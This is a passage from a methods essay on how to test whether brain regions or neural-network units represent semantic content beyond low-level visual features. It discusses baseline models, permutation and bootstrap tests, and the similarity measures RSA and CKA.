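| PPA | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |
| RSC | 0.026 | 0.053 |

These p-values are not corrected for the number of tests, so the RSC results are weak. The gap was wide in OPA and PPA. The Gabor model still explains more variance even if we credit all the shared variance to surfaces.

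The ranking held when Shafer-Skelton and colleagues changed the number of voxels, the time window or the task. When they divided each voxel's score by its noise ceiling, however, the 27-feature model did explain significant unique variance in PPA, though still less than the Gabor features. The evidence that the Gabor model explains more is therefore stronger than the evidence that surfaces add nothing.

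### Why the ranking may have reversed

Shafer-Skelton and colleagues suggest that the earlier baseline lacked motion. When a camera moves through a room, nearby things move across the picture faster than distant ones, an effect called motion parallax. A floor close to the camera therefore produces fast motion at the bottom of the screen. A surface model has a feature for nearby floors, which would coincide with this motion, while a baseline made from still frames has no feature for it. The surface model would then better predict the responses of even a voxel that responded only to motion. A still Gabor pyramid does not have this problem with photographs, because they contain no motion.

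This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it by adding motion features to the baseline for the films. Photographs also lack parallax, one of the cues viewers can use to work out depth. If the scene areas use parallax to compute the layout of surfaces, a surface model should do worse on photographs than on films, even though the areas do represent surfaces. An experiment using films and a baseline that includes motion would distinguish the two explanations, and Shafer-Skelton and colleagues recommend it. The question matters beyond these two studies because most work on the scene areas has used only still images, as Kamps, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Representation of navigational affordances and ego-motion in the occipital place area*.

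The newer surface models also had no feature for the sky, because depth sensors cannot measure it, and they used coarser distances. Shafer-Skelton and colleagues doubt that the missing sky feature matters much, because a version of the 2019 model without it came second among the three surface models that Lescroart and Gallant tried. They also doubt that the coarser distances explain the result, because a 2019 version with only ten features and no distances did nearly as well as the full model.

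The number of features is harder to dismiss. A Gabor model with 1,425 features would have been at a disadvantage against a surface model with 91 because it has more weights to estimate. Partly for this reason, Shafer-Skelton and colleagues cut their Gabor model to 300 features, after finding similar results with 1,425 in one pilot participant.

But their design may have favored the model with more features. They tested the models on scanner runs left out of the fitting, but did not divide the photographs into training and test sets. Each person completed 36 runs of nearly seven minutes, with a new trial every 2.5 seconds, so each of the 300 photographs probably appeared more than ten times and in both training and test runs. If so, extra features help a model whatever they describe. A regression with 300 independent features can reproduce any pattern of average responses to 300 photographs,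 even if the features are random numbers. With 108 random features it would capture about 36% of the variance in that pattern, and with 27 about 9%. Noise and the ridge penalty would shrink these differences but not change their order. Holding out photographs, or adding a control model of 300 random numbers per photograph, would show how much of the Gabor model's lead comes from edges.

The reversal is thus good evidence that the surface model's lead depends on the films, the baseline and the scoring, but it does not show which of these made the difference.

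### What each baseline removes

The simplest baseline is the brightness of every pixel. Every property of a picture follows from its pixels, but a linear regression can only weight the pixels and add them up. For example, a voxel might respond to a vertical edge at one place, no matter which side is brighter. Relative to the average brightness, an edge that is bright on the left is the exact negative of one that is bright on the right. If the pixel model predicts a rise of 1 for one edge, it has to predict a fall of 1 for the other, so its best fit is to predict no change for either. Subtracting the pixel model's predictions therefore removes the effects of brightness at particular places, but the data still contain this voxel's response to edges.

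What a baseline removes is whatever a linear regression can build from its features. The common choices for pictures and films differ as follows.

| Baseline | What its features measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Brightness at each point | Edges whose light and dark sides can swap |
| GIST | Average strength of each orientation and spatial frequency in each cell of a coarse grid | Where in a cell an edge lies |
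| Gabor pyramid | Strength of each orientation and frequency at many positions and scales | Colour, motion, combinations of edges |
| Gabor pyramid with colour | The same, plus contrasts between colours | Motion, combinations of edges |
| Motion energy | Output of Gabor filters whose stripes drift over time | Colour, combinations of edges |
| Texture statistics | How the outputs of different filters vary together | Colour, whole shapes |
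| Untrained network | Output of random filters in a network's architecture | Anything that only training produces |
| Early layers of a trained network | Filters learned for a task such as naming objects | Complex shapes and object parts |

This order of strength is only rough. Shafer-Skelton and colleagues report that in Lescroart and Gallant's data, the Gabor pyramid performed more than twice as well as GIST in the scene areas. In *A Texture Statistics Encoding Model Reveals Hierarchical Feature Selectivity across Human Visual Cortex*, Henderson, Tarr and Wehbe (2023) found the opposite order in some higher areas, using the same fMRI recordings as in their work on low-level tuning. A GIST model with a 4 × 4 grid slightly outperformed their texture model there, and the texture model slightly outperformed their Gabor model.

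The two results are compatible because the Gabor models were different. Lescroart and Gallant's filters covered the whole picture. Henderson and colleagues' Gabor model had 16 features for each voxel, from four orientations and four frequencies measured within a single window. Their GIST model measured the same 16 channels in each of 16 cells covering the whole picture. It could therefore describe a voxel that responds to vertical lines at the upper left and horizontal lines at the lower right, which a model with a single window cannot. Henderson and colleagues think this is why GIST did unexpectedly well in areas such as PPA, where voxels respond to large parts of the picture. A claim to have beaten "a Gabor model" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many filters that model had and where they were.

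Colour improves predictions of responses even in V1. In a conference abstract, *Color and retinal optics improve the prediction of occipital fMRI responses to natural scenes*, Bosten, Racey and colleagues (2025) added two colour channels to a Gabor pyramid that had used only luminance. The correlation between predicted and measured V1 responses rose by about 20%. A 20% rise in a correlation is a 44% rise in its square. Simulating the optics of the eye added a further 5% to the correlation. If the baseline is greyscale, labels such as "sky" or "grass" would account for some of the variance that colour alone explains. Shafer-Skelton and colleagues avoided this by showing greyscale photographs. Henderson and colleagues showed colour photographs but computed their texture features from greyscale copies.

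Gabor filters are also not the best possible low-level features, as the recordings from monkey V1 already suggested. In *Unsupervised Feature Learning Improves Prediction of Human Brain Activity in Response to Natural Images*, Güçlü and van Gerven (2014) used an algorithm that learned filters from 50,000 unlabelled patches of photographs. The algorithm had to represent each patch with as few active filters as possible, and the filters it learned resemble the cells of V1. These learned features predicted the recordings of Kay and colleagues better than a Gabor pyramid of similar size (10,000 features against 10,921). Among voxels for which a model explained more than a tenth of the variance, the average R² in V1 was 0.28 for the learned features and 0.24 for the Gabor features, and in V3 it was 0.21 and 0.16. Because the patches were unlabelled, category knowledge cannot account for the improvement.

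### Texture statistics and untrained networks

A linear regression on a Gabor pyramid can only add the effects of separate filters, so it cannot describe a voxel that responds to a corner but to neither of the two lines that form it. Texture statistics fill part of this gap. Henderson and colleagues used a texture model that Portilla and Simoncelli designed in 2000. It starts with filters at four orientations and four frequencies, then measures how their outputs correlate across orientations, scales and nearby positions. These correlations, together with simpler averages, give 641 features. Some distinguish the regular stripes of window blinds or zebras, and others distinguish junctions between lines, such as bent knees and elbows.

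The texture model predicted most voxels above chance in every area that Henderson and colleagues examined, though less well further from V1. They divided its features into simple averages and correlations. The simple averages explained more unique variance than the correlations in V1 to V4. The correlations explained more in the extrastriate body area, a region that responds strongly to pictures of bodies, and the two contributed about equally in the scene areas. So if a label such as "person" beats a Gabor model in the body area, the first alternative to rule out is a response to junctions.

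The texture model also did slightly better than the first layer of AlexNet and slightly worse than the second. Researchers can therefore use either the texture model or AlexNet's early layers to cover combinations of edges, though the risks differ. Portilla and Simoncelli wrote the texture model's statistics by hand. AlexNet learned its filters by sorting photographs into 1,000 object categories, and Henderson and colleagues note that even its early layers may include features specific to objects.

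An untrained network avoids that problem. Its weights are random, so it cannot have learned any categories, but it has the same sequence of local filters, thresholds and pooling steps as a trained one. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well*, compared trained and untrained networks as models of a high-level visual region. The trained ones accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance. If this is a relative increase, the untrained networks reached almost two-thirds of the trained networks' score. Comparing a trained network only with chance would attribute that share of its score to training.

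The remaining third is not all due to semantic features, because training gives a network better filters for edges and textures as well as categories. A trained network's lead over an untrained one shows that learned features matter, but researchers need a Gabor or texture baseline to find out which ones.

### Two findings that used GIST

The choice of baseline affects how to interpret two other studies of the scene areas. In 2017, Bonner and Epstein reported that OPA carries information about where a person could walk in a scene. *Computational mechanisms underlying cortical responses to the affordance properties of visual scenes* (Bonner and Epstein, 2018) describes the method. They showed 50 photographs of rooms to people in a scanner, had other people trace the paths they would take on each photograph, and computed how often the paths led in each direction. In an RSA, photographs with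 similar paths tended to evoke similar patterns in the scene areas, most strongly in OPA, but not in early visual cortex.

Yet Shafer-Skelton and colleagues found that GIST features matched OPA responses better than the paths did, and that the paths contributed only a small amount of unique information. A Gabor pyramid covering the whole picture would be a harder test. Such a pyramid performed more than twice as well as GIST in Lescroart and Gallant's data, so it might also account for the small part that only the paths now explain.

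Henriksson, Mur and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Rapid Invariant Encoding of Scene Layout in Human OPA*, built scenes from five elements: a left wall, a right wall, a back wall, a floor and a ceiling. Each element could be present or absent, which gives 2⁵ = 32 layouts. They rendered every layout as an empty room, a fenced space and an urban space, and showed the 96 pictures to 22 people. In V1, GIST explained the dissimilarities between response patterns better than any simple model of the layout. In OPA, a model with a separate weight for each of the five elements explained them better than GIST did.

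That comparison somewhat favored the winning model, which had five adjustable weights, while GIST was a single fixed dissimilarity matrix. A layout model that weighted all five elements equally, and so had no more freedom than GIST, did not differ significantly from GIST in OPA. Henriksson and colleagues tested the fitted weights on people left out of the fitting, so the weights reflect more than noise in the fitted data. But a GIST model with adjustable weights on its features might have performed as well.

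### Can a baseline be too strong?

A baseline can be so strong that it hides the high-level representation researchers are looking for. Suppose the baseline for the beach unit is the activations of the layer directly below it. The unit computes a weighted sum of those activations and then typically sets negative values to zero. A linear regression on that layer can predict the weighted sum perfectly, so adding a label could not improve the prediction, even if the unit responded to every beach and to nothing else.

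Low-level features can have the same effect to a lesser degree, because a system has to build high-level representations from them. Shafer-Skelton and colleagues make this argument about their own result. A single Gabor filter gives little information about the shape of a room, but the pattern of orientations and frequencies across a picture is enough to compute much of the room's layout, and people seem to rely on such patterns when they judge scenes. Matching every orientation and frequency at every place in a greyscale picture would reproduce the whole picture, including the layout. The Gabor features may therefore have predicted the scene areas well because together they describe surfaces.

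Bonner and Epstein's 2018 study supports part of this argument. They passed their 50 photographs through a network trained to classify scenes. Information about paths increased over the early layers and peaked in the fifth of eight, which accounted for more than half of the variance in OPA that the paths explained. This information depended heavily on fine detail, on horizontal and vertical lines, and on the lower half of the picture. The network therefore computed paths from edges, so subtracting everything that edges can predict would have removed some of the path information too.

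Bonner and Epstein take the overlap between the fifth layer and the paths as a sign that the network could be a model of how OPA computes paths. Someone using that layer as a baseline would count the same overlap against the claim that OPA represents paths. The regression gives the same numbers either way, so the choice between these readings has to rest on something else.

Shafer-Skelton and colleagues' data also limit this argument. If Gabor features had succeeded because they describe surfaces, they should have explained mostly the same variance as the surface models. In OPA and PPA, however, the variance explained only by the Gabor model was significantly larger than the variance it shared with either surface model (p < 0.0027 for the 108-feature model, p < 0.0061 for the 27-feature model). Gabor features may still describe aspects of layout that the surface models omit, such as the exact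 position of a corner, which could explain this result. If the test runs repeated the training photographs, the Gabor model's unique variance may also be partly due to the number of features.

A better way around the problem is to change the low-level features and test whether the response persists. Henriksson and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish two layouts in one surface texture, using the activity they evoked, and tested it on the same layouts in another texture. In OPA, most pairs remained distinguishable. In V1, the classifier did well within a texture and much worse across textures. The pictures still shared some edges, because the lines where walls meet the floor stay in the same place in all three textures. But V1 receives those edges too, and they were not enough for its classifier to do well across textures. This is evidence for the second sense of "high-level", tolerance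 to low-level change, and it does not require deciding which features to subtract. It covers only three textures and simple rendered rooms.

When a semantic model adds no predictive power to a Gabor pyramid, the baseline may be too strong, because the system may still represent meaning in a form that Gabor features can predict. But that possibility isn't evidence that it does, so the semantic claim still needs support from a different kind of test, such as Henriksson and colleagues' change of texture.

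### When labels beat a deep network

Comparisons with strong baselines are informative because such baselines do not always account for everything that labels explain. In *Deep neural networks and visuo-semantic models explain complementary components*, Jozwik, Kietzmann and colleagues (2023) found that labels explained variance that a deep network did not. They analysed magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings from 15 people who had viewed 92 pictures of faces, bodies, animals and other objects on a grey background. MEG measures the magnetic fields of brain activity many times a second.

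Jozwik and colleagues used a baseline and a semantic model to predict how dissimilar the brain's responses to each pair of pictures were, and scored both on pictures left out of the fitting. The baseline consisted of all the layers of two networks that had learned to classify 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 categories. One network passes information only forwards, and the other also has feedback loops within each layer. For the semantic model, volunteers described the pictures, and a second group checked which descriptions applied to each picture. This produced 229 labels, 119 for features such as "green" or "eye" and 110 for categories such as "dog" or "face".

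In V1 to V3, the networks explained more than the labels from 66 to 128 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and again at some later times. In high-level visual areas, the labels explained more than the networks for most of the period from 146 to 488 milliseconds, and only the labels explained unique variance. As in the earlier comparison of Gabor and category models, this crossover makes a general bias towards labels unlikely.

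Jozwik and colleagues then split the labels into seven groups. Labels for colour, texture and shape explained no variance in the high-level areas. Labels for object parts ("eye", "wheel") and for everyday categories explained variance that the networks did not. These results support the semantic reading, because the labels closest to low-level vision were the ones that explained no variance. But an eye is also a visual pattern, so the object-part labels may have succeeded because they captured shapes that the networks had not learned to represent.

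The baseline was also less flexible than the label model, which had a separate weight for each of its 229 labels. The networks had only 26 weights in all, one for each layer at each step of processing. The regression could change the weight of a whole layer, but couldn't emphasise the units within it that distinguish faces from other things. Jozwik and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks accounted well for high-level areas only after researchers added semantic features or recombined the networks' own features to emphasise such divisions. Their result shows that the labels describe something missing from the networks' layers as they stand, but a network model with adjustable weights for single units might have matched the label model.

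A deep network trained on category labels is not a low-level baseline. If the labels explain variance that the network does not, this considerably strengthens the semantic claim, because the network could already predict much of the variance that categories share with edges. If the labels explain nothing more, the result is hard to interpret, since the network may have learned the categories during training.

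### Choosing a baseline from the stimuli

The first step is to list every property that varies across the stimuli and reaches the system. For greyscale photographs, these are brightness and the position, orientation and spatial frequency of edges. Colour photographs also require colour channels, and films require motion energy. A baseline for a vision network should use the resized and cropped picture that enters the network, and doesn't have to model the optics of an eye. If the list omits a property, its effect can be mistaken for an effect of meaning, and the size of the error depends on how closely that property correlates with meaning.

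The baseline's features should cover the same part of the image as the target does. If the beach unit responds to an entire photograph, 16 Gabor features in one small window would be a weak baseline. The features should also capture combinations of edges, through texture statistics or an untrained copy of the network under study. The untrained copy is especially useful for artificial systems because it has the same architecture and takes very little compute to run.

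Features trained on the labels in question belong in a separate comparison. For the beach unit in a network that classifies colour photographs, a suitable baseline would combine a colour Gabor pyramid over the whole picture, texture statistics and the matching layer of an untrained copy of the network. A researcher can report the variance that the semantic model uniquely explains beyond each of these and beyond all of them combined, and only then add the layers of a trained network. If the label "beach" explains unique variance beyond the first set but not after the trained layers are added, edges, colour and texture as measured do not explain the unit's response, but the trained network may already contain its own beach feature.

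## Which statistical tests does a claimed advantage need?

If category labels raise the explained variance of the beach unit's activation from 0.20 to 0.30, that result comes from one set of test pictures and one trained network. The numbers would differ somewhat with other pictures or if the network were retrained from a different random start. A statistical test compares the result with those that would occur if a stated hypothesis, called the null hypothesis, were true. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as large under that hypothesis, and researchers usually reject the hypothesis if p is below 0.05. A claimed semantic advantage involves four null hypotheses, and rejecting one does not necessarily reject the others.

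### Four null hypotheses

As before, R²(S), R²(G) and R²(G,S) are the true explained variances of the semantic, Gabor and joint models. The smallest addition a researcher would count as important is m.

| Null hypothesis | Statement | What rejecting it supports |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | R²(S) ≤ 0 | The labels predict the response to some degree |
| No lead | R²(S) ≤ R²(G) | The labels predict it better than Gabor features do |
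| No addition | R²(G,S) − R²(G) ≤ 0 | The labels explain something that the Gabor features do not |
| Minimum effect | R²(G,S) − R²(G) ≤ m | The labels add more than m |

The null hypothesis of no prediction is usually the easiest to reject. The label "beach" predicts better than chance even for a unit that responds only to horizontal lines, though it may predict worse than a good Gabor baseline and add nothing to it. Shafer-Skelton and colleagues found this pattern in the scene areas, where their surface models predicted better than chance but worse than the Gabor model, and added no significant unique variance to it.

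The same thing happens in language models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports an experiment on BERT in which linear probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from each layer. The probes did much better than random guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 100 copies of the network with random weights. The later layers showed a rising trend, so a larger experiment might find a difference. A comparison with guessing alone would have suggested that every layer had learned something about sentiment.

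If labels predict a unit's responses better than Gabor features do, they also explain some variance that Gabor features don't, given enough data to fit the joint model well. This is because the raw advantage equals the labels' unique variance minus the Gabor features' unique variance, and with enough data neither can be negative. Labels that score lower than Gabor features can still explain unique variance. So to claim that a unit responds to more than edges, researchers need to reject the no-addition null. To claim that the extra part matters, they also need to reject the minimum-effect null.

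### A permutation test, step by step

A permutation test creates the null hypothesis artificially by shuffling the data. Lescroart and colleagues used one for their three models of the scene areas:

1. Compute the real score. They fitted and tested each model as usual, and averaged its score over a region's voxels.
2. Shuffle the features across photographs, so that a photograph of a beach might receive the labels of a kitchen.
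3. Repeat the whole analysis with the shuffled features, including the fitting of the weights.
4. Do this 10,000 times, which gives 10,000 scores for a model with no real relation to the responses.
5. Compare. The real score was significant if it exceeded 95% of the shuffled ones.

With B shuffles, the p-value is (1 + the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1). The smallest possible value is 1/(B + 1), or about 0.048 for 20 shuffles and 0.0001 for 10,000.

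Shafer-Skelton and colleagues fitted their models once and then shuffled the test responses 10,000 times against the fixed predictions, which takes less computing time than refitting after every shuffle. This works if the test photographs are new. But if the same photographs appear in training and test runs, as they probably did in that experiment, a model with random features can memorise the response to each photograph. Shuffling the test responses removes the benefit of memorising, so the random features would look significant. The comparison stays fair if the researcher instead shuffles the features among the photographs, keeps the same assignment in training and test runs, and refits, because the shuffled models can then memorise too.

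Shuffling the labels tests only the null hypothesis that labels don't predict responses. It breaks the labels' link to edges as well as to responses. Beach images often contain horizontal lines, so even if a unit responds only to those lines, the real label "beach" would still predict its responses better than almost every shuffled label.

Lescroart and colleagues also used the shuffled models to test differences between models, counting a difference as significant if it exceeded 95% of the differences between shuffled models. But the null hypothesis that neither model is better also covers two models that predict equally well, whereas shuffled models have no predictive power. This matters when researchers compare explained variances directly. With 126 test pictures, the squared correlation of a useless model varies with a standard deviation of about 0.01, while that of a model that truly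 explains 0.25 of the variance varies by about 0.07. A gap of 0.05 that would be extreme between two useless models would therefore be unremarkable between two good ones. Lescroart and colleagues reduced this problem by applying Fisher's transformation to the correlations, which makes their spread nearly the same at every size.

### Testing what the labels add

A paired bootstrap tests the no-lead and no-addition nulls more directly. The researcher draws test pictures with replacement until the sample is as large as the test set, scores both models on that sample, and records the difference. This difference is R²(S) − R²(G) for the no-lead null and R²(G,S) − R²(G) for the no-addition null. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the differences forms a confidence interval. The pairing helps because a draw with many difficult pictures lowers both scores, and much of that effect cancels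 when one is subtracted from the other.

If the interval lies above zero, the researcher can reject the null. If it lies above m, the researcher can also reject the minimum-effect null. An interval from 0.08 to 0.12 for the beach labels would rule out an addition of 0.05 or less, but not one of 0.10. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) recommends testing against a threshold chosen in advance, typically zero. An ordinary shuffle can't test a threshold above zero, because it produces data in which the labels add nothing, whereas the minimum-effect null allows them to add as much as m.

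This bootstrap measures only the variation due to the choice of test pictures. To include variation in the fitted models, the researcher must also resample the training pictures and refit both models each time. The training and test sets must be resampled separately so that no picture appears in both, because a model could score well on a shared picture by memorising it.

The no-addition null can also be tested by permutation, but with a different shuffle. Shuffling only the labels while keeping the Gabor features in place also breaks the relation between the predictors of interest and the other predictors, as Brainder's *Simplifying Freedman-Lane* (2020), a blog post on statistics for brain imaging, points out. In the beach example, a ridge penalty shrinks the Gabor weights and leaves part of the response to edges unexplained. Real labels can predict some of that remainder because they vary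 along with edges, but shuffled labels can't. The real labels would therefore predict the response better than shuffled ones even if the unit responded only to edges.

Freedman and Lane proposed a method in 1983 that keeps this relation intact:

1. Fit the Gabor model alone, and keep its predictions and its errors.
2. Shuffle the errors across pictures and add them to the predictions. In these artificial responses, the effect of edges remains and the labels add nothing beyond it.
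3. Fit the Gabor model and the joint model to the artificial responses, and compute the labels' unique variance.
4. Repeat many times, and compare the real unique variance with the results.

The null distribution now includes any gain the labels get merely from their correlation with edges. PRIMER-e's *Conditional tests*, a guide to statistical software, stresses that the baseline must stay in the model at every shuffle, because the shuffled errors are no longer independent of it. It also cites simulations in which the method performed well against alternatives. If the baseline has nearly as many features as there are pictures, it fits the noise and leaves errors that are too small. One remedy is to take the errors from pictures left out of the fit.

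### What to resample

What a test resamples determines what its result applies to. In *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with simulated RSA experiments. They created two models that performed equally well on a pool of 1,000 stimuli, and ran each experiment on a smaller random selection from the pool. On any one selection, one model does better by chance. When tests treated only the subjects as a random sample, the false-positive rate rose with the number of subjects, because the chance difference was measured more precisely. It reached 60% with 40 subjects, instead of the intended 5%. Bootstraps that also resampled the stimuli kept the rate below 5%.

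Resampling subjects and stimuli together overstates the uncertainty, because the measurement noise then counts three times. Schütt and colleagues correct for this with two further bootstraps, one over subjects and one over stimuli:

corrected variance = 2(V_subjects + V_stimuli) − V_both

Each of the two single bootstraps includes the noise once, so doubling their sum includes it four times. V_both includes it three times, so subtracting V_both leaves the noise included once. The corrected estimate was accurate with at least 20 subjects and 40 stimuli.

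In representational similarity analysis (RSA), researchers must resample stimuli, not pairs of stimuli. A hundred pictures give 4,950 dissimilarities, but each picture affects 99 of them, so treating them as independent would greatly exaggerate the evidence. Schütt and colleagues resample the stimuli and leave out every pair made of two copies of the same stimulus.

For artificial networks, training seeds take the place of subjects. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Most studies of BERT used one released copy, and Sellam and colleagues note that their results may not hold for other copies trained the same way. They trained 25 copies that differed only in their seeds, and proposed a bootstrap that resamples seeds and test examples together.

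| What the researcher resamples | What the result applies to |
|---|---|
| Stimuli | Other stimuli of the same kind, in the same network or people |
| Stimuli and subjects | Other people from the same population |
| Stimuli and training seeds | Other networks from the same training procedure |
| Stimuli and models | Other models like the ones in the sample |

Resampling models supports the broadest conclusion, but that conclusion is also the hardest to justify. Publicly available models are not a random sample, and many share training data or architecture, so twenty of them may provide much less evidence than twenty independent ones. Resampling seeds is difficult when the claim concerns a single unit, because if the beach unit is number 217 in one network, unit 217 in a retrained copy may respond to something else. The researcher then needs a quantity that exists in every copy, such as the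 share of units in a layer for which labels add more than m.

Few studies can train a large model many times, and a bootstrap over a handful of seeds underestimates the variance. With n seeds, the bootstrap estimate is on average (n − 1)/n of the true variance, or 80% with five seeds. Multiplying by n/(n − 1) corrects the average, but an estimate from five seeds is still rough.

### Many units and the best layer

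In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found voxels that predicted the situations, because it did not correct for the number of voxels tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration on a BERT model with random weights. Some of the many activation dimensions across its layers correlated with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences at p < 0.05.

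Testing 4,096 units at the 0.05 level yields about 205 false positives if no unit has any relation to the labels. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.000012. A permutation test needs at least 81,919 shuffles to reach a p-value that small. Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict, since it limits the expected share of false positives among the units reported.

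Another approach is to record the highest score among all units in each shuffle. A unit's score on the unshuffled data is significant if it exceeds 95% of these maxima. Ten thousand shuffles are plenty, and the method accounts for correlations between units as long as each shuffle is applied identically to all of them.

Testing several layers and reporting the best one raises the chance of a false positive. If a researcher tests twelve layers with independent scores and no real effect, the chance that at least one reaches p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) analyses this problem for similarity scores between two networks, where researchers often compare every pair of layers and report the maximum. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. The upper bound on the expected maximum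 grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs, so deeper networks can look more similar only because there are more pairs to choose from.

They correct for this by repeating the selection inside the test. They apply one shuffle to all layers of a network, find the best pair again, and compare the real maximum with the maxima from repeated shuffles. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same procedure and explains that the shuffle must be the same for all layers because this preserves the relations between layers within each network and breaks only the match between networks. For the beach labels, the equivalent is to shuffle the Gabor model's errors in the same order for every layer and record the largest unique variance each time.

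This corrects the p-value but not the estimated size of the effect, because the best of twelve noisy estimates is too high on average. To get a fair estimate, the researcher can choose the layer on one set of pictures and report its score on another. Baselines need equal treatment, so if the researcher uses the best of a trained network's twelve layers, they should also use the best layer of its untrained copy.

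### Why small effects become significant in networks

Unlike a voxel, a network unit usually has a noise ceiling of 1, so there is hardly any measurement noise to hide a small effect. Researchers can also test the unit on almost any number of pictures, which shrinks the uncertainty from sampling pictures towards zero.

Suppose that the beach unit responds only to the amount of horizontal contrast. The Gabor baseline measures that contrast with a small error, whose variance is a tenth of the contrast's. The label "beach" correlates with the contrast at 0.5. The baseline then explains 0.909 of the variance in the unit's activation. Adding the label raises this to 0.912, because the label helps correct the error. The label therefore has a unique variance of about 0.003, although the unit doesn't respond to beaches as such.

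With 1,000 pictures, this addition would typically be about 5.5 standard errors from zero, with a p-value below one in ten million. In a voxel with the same tuning but a noise ceiling of 0.25, it would be 0.9 standard errors from zero, and the researcher would need about 4,400 pictures for the typical result to reach p = 0.05. More data would not correct the mistake in either case, because the labels do add something to this baseline, and a valid test will reject the null hypothesis that they add nothing, given enough data.

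In networks, then, the claim must rest on the size of the effect and its confidence interval. A p-value near zero shows only that the added variance isn't exactly zero, which is expected when labels and edges vary together and no baseline is perfect. Researchers should also report how much variance the joint model leaves unexplained. In a voxel, that variance may be noise, but in a noiseless unit, all of it is a response to something the models miss. The unexplained variance in the example is 0.088, about thirty times the label's unique variance, so a slightly better measure of contrast could easily account for the label's share.

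### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

The wrong model can still have a large, statistically significant lead. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested how often this happens by generating data from known models. They began with 4.5 million human judgments. In each trial, a person saw three of 1,854 object photographs and picked the odd one out.

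Avitan and Golan took the final-layer activations of 20 vision networks and fitted a linear transformation to each, so that the similarities between transformed activations predicted people's choices. For a layer of 1,000 units, such a transformation has a million adjustable weights. Several networks came close to the noise ceiling on new pictures, and no network was significantly better than all the others.

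Avitan and Golan then treated each fitted network in turn as the true model. They used it to generate artificial choices with as much randomness as human ones, and fitted all 20 networks to these choices from scratch. A simulation succeeded if the network that had generated the choices also predicted new ones best, which would happen 5% of the time by chance. They ran 600 simulations for each amount of data. The success rate was below 20% with a few thousand training trials, below 50% with 100,000, and still below 80% with 4.2 million.

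The errors were systematic. One network, a version of CLIP trained to match pictures with captions, often predicted other networks' data best. Four of the 20 networks ranked worse than second on average when predicting their own data. Reducing every network to 500 features did not help, so the number of weights was not the main cause. Networks were harder to identify if fitting greatly changed the distances between their pictures, or if their transformed activations varied along many dimensions. In a larger set of 30 networks, the best predictor belonged to the right broad class (trained with labels, without labels, or on pictures with text) only 73.7% of the time, even with 4.2 million trials.

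Less flexible transformations made the true network easier to identify but predicted human choices less well. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) deny that this trade-off is inevitable in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*. They compared networks that differed only in their training seeds, using a mapping that undoes each unit's nonlinear activation function, applies a linear map and then reapplies the function. This mapping was better than ridge regression at both predicting the matching layer and distinguishing between layers. A stricter mapping that matches individual units and a more flexible mapping that uses a seven-layer network both distinguished layers less well. This shows that the right kind of flexibility can improve both prediction and identification. However, Thobani and colleagues knew the activation function of their simulated networks, and telling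 layers apart is a different task from identifying one of twenty networks.

Avitan and Golan's percentages also don't carry over directly to network activations, which are far less noisy than human choices. They cite earlier simulations with noiseless activations in which regression identified most but not all of the true networks. Their main point still applies to semantic and Gabor models. Flexible weights can let a wrong model imitate the right one, even though scoring on new pictures prevents it from winning by fitting noise.

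Researchers can test whether their analysis would favour a semantic model even if the unit responded only to low-level features. They can generate artificial activations from the fitted Gabor model, add its shuffled errors, and run the entire analysis on them. If the semantic model often outperforms the Gabor model on these data, its advantage on the real unit is weak evidence of a semantic response. Generating activations from the semantic model instead shows whether the analysis can detect such a response. Since the true model is rarely among the candidates, a harder check is to generate activations from low-level features that the baseline omits, such as colour or line junctions, and count how often the semantic labels appear to improve predictions.

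## What can make two networks look alike without shared high-level content?

Two scene classifiers that both represent pictures of beaches as similar to each other and different from pictures of kitchens may share the concept of a beach, or they may only respond to horizontal lines in the same way. A similarity score can also rise for reasons unrelated to either, such as the width of the networks or the number of pictures. It can also stay low when two networks compute the same thing.

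### What RSA and CKA compute

Both measures start from a table with one row and one column per stimulus. Let x_i be the list of activations that stimulus i produces in network A, and y_i the list it produces in network B. In RSA, the entries are dissimilarities:

D_A(i, j) = 1 − corr(x_i, x_j) and D_B(i, j) = 1 − corr(y_i, y_j)

RSA = corr(D_A, D_B), over all pairs with i < j

Some researchers use Euclidean distances instead, or correlate ranks. In linear CKA, the entries are inner products. After centring each unit's activations on zero, K(i, j) = x_i · x_j and L(i, j) = y_i · y_j, and

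CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √(Σ K(i, j)² × Σ L(i, j)²)

with each sum over all i and j. This gives the same number as the version with XᵀY. It is 1 when the two tables are proportional.

Each unit adds a table to K whose entry for stimuli i and j is the product of the unit's activations for those two stimuli. Doubling a unit's activations quadruples its contribution, so features with large variance dominate the score. Suppose two networks both respond to horizontal contrast, but one also responds to dogs and the other to cars. If the three features are uncorrelated and contrast has ten times the variance of the others, CKA is 10² / (10² + 1²) = 0.99, which is almost perfect even though the networks share no object category.

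### Similarity inherited from the pictures

Even random networks can get a high similarity score. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two random networks by adding different random noise to every weight of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then compared first-layer activations for 20 pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The two random networks had a CKA of 0.99. The original network and a copy trained further on CIFAR-10 had a CKA of only 0.95, although one would expect those two to have much more in common.

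Two random networks can look alike because random filters still give similar outputs for similar pictures. Two photographs of a bright sky above dark ground match in most pixels, so they produce similar activity in each network. The networks' similarity tables, K and L, then both resemble K⁰, the table of similarities between the pictures themselves.
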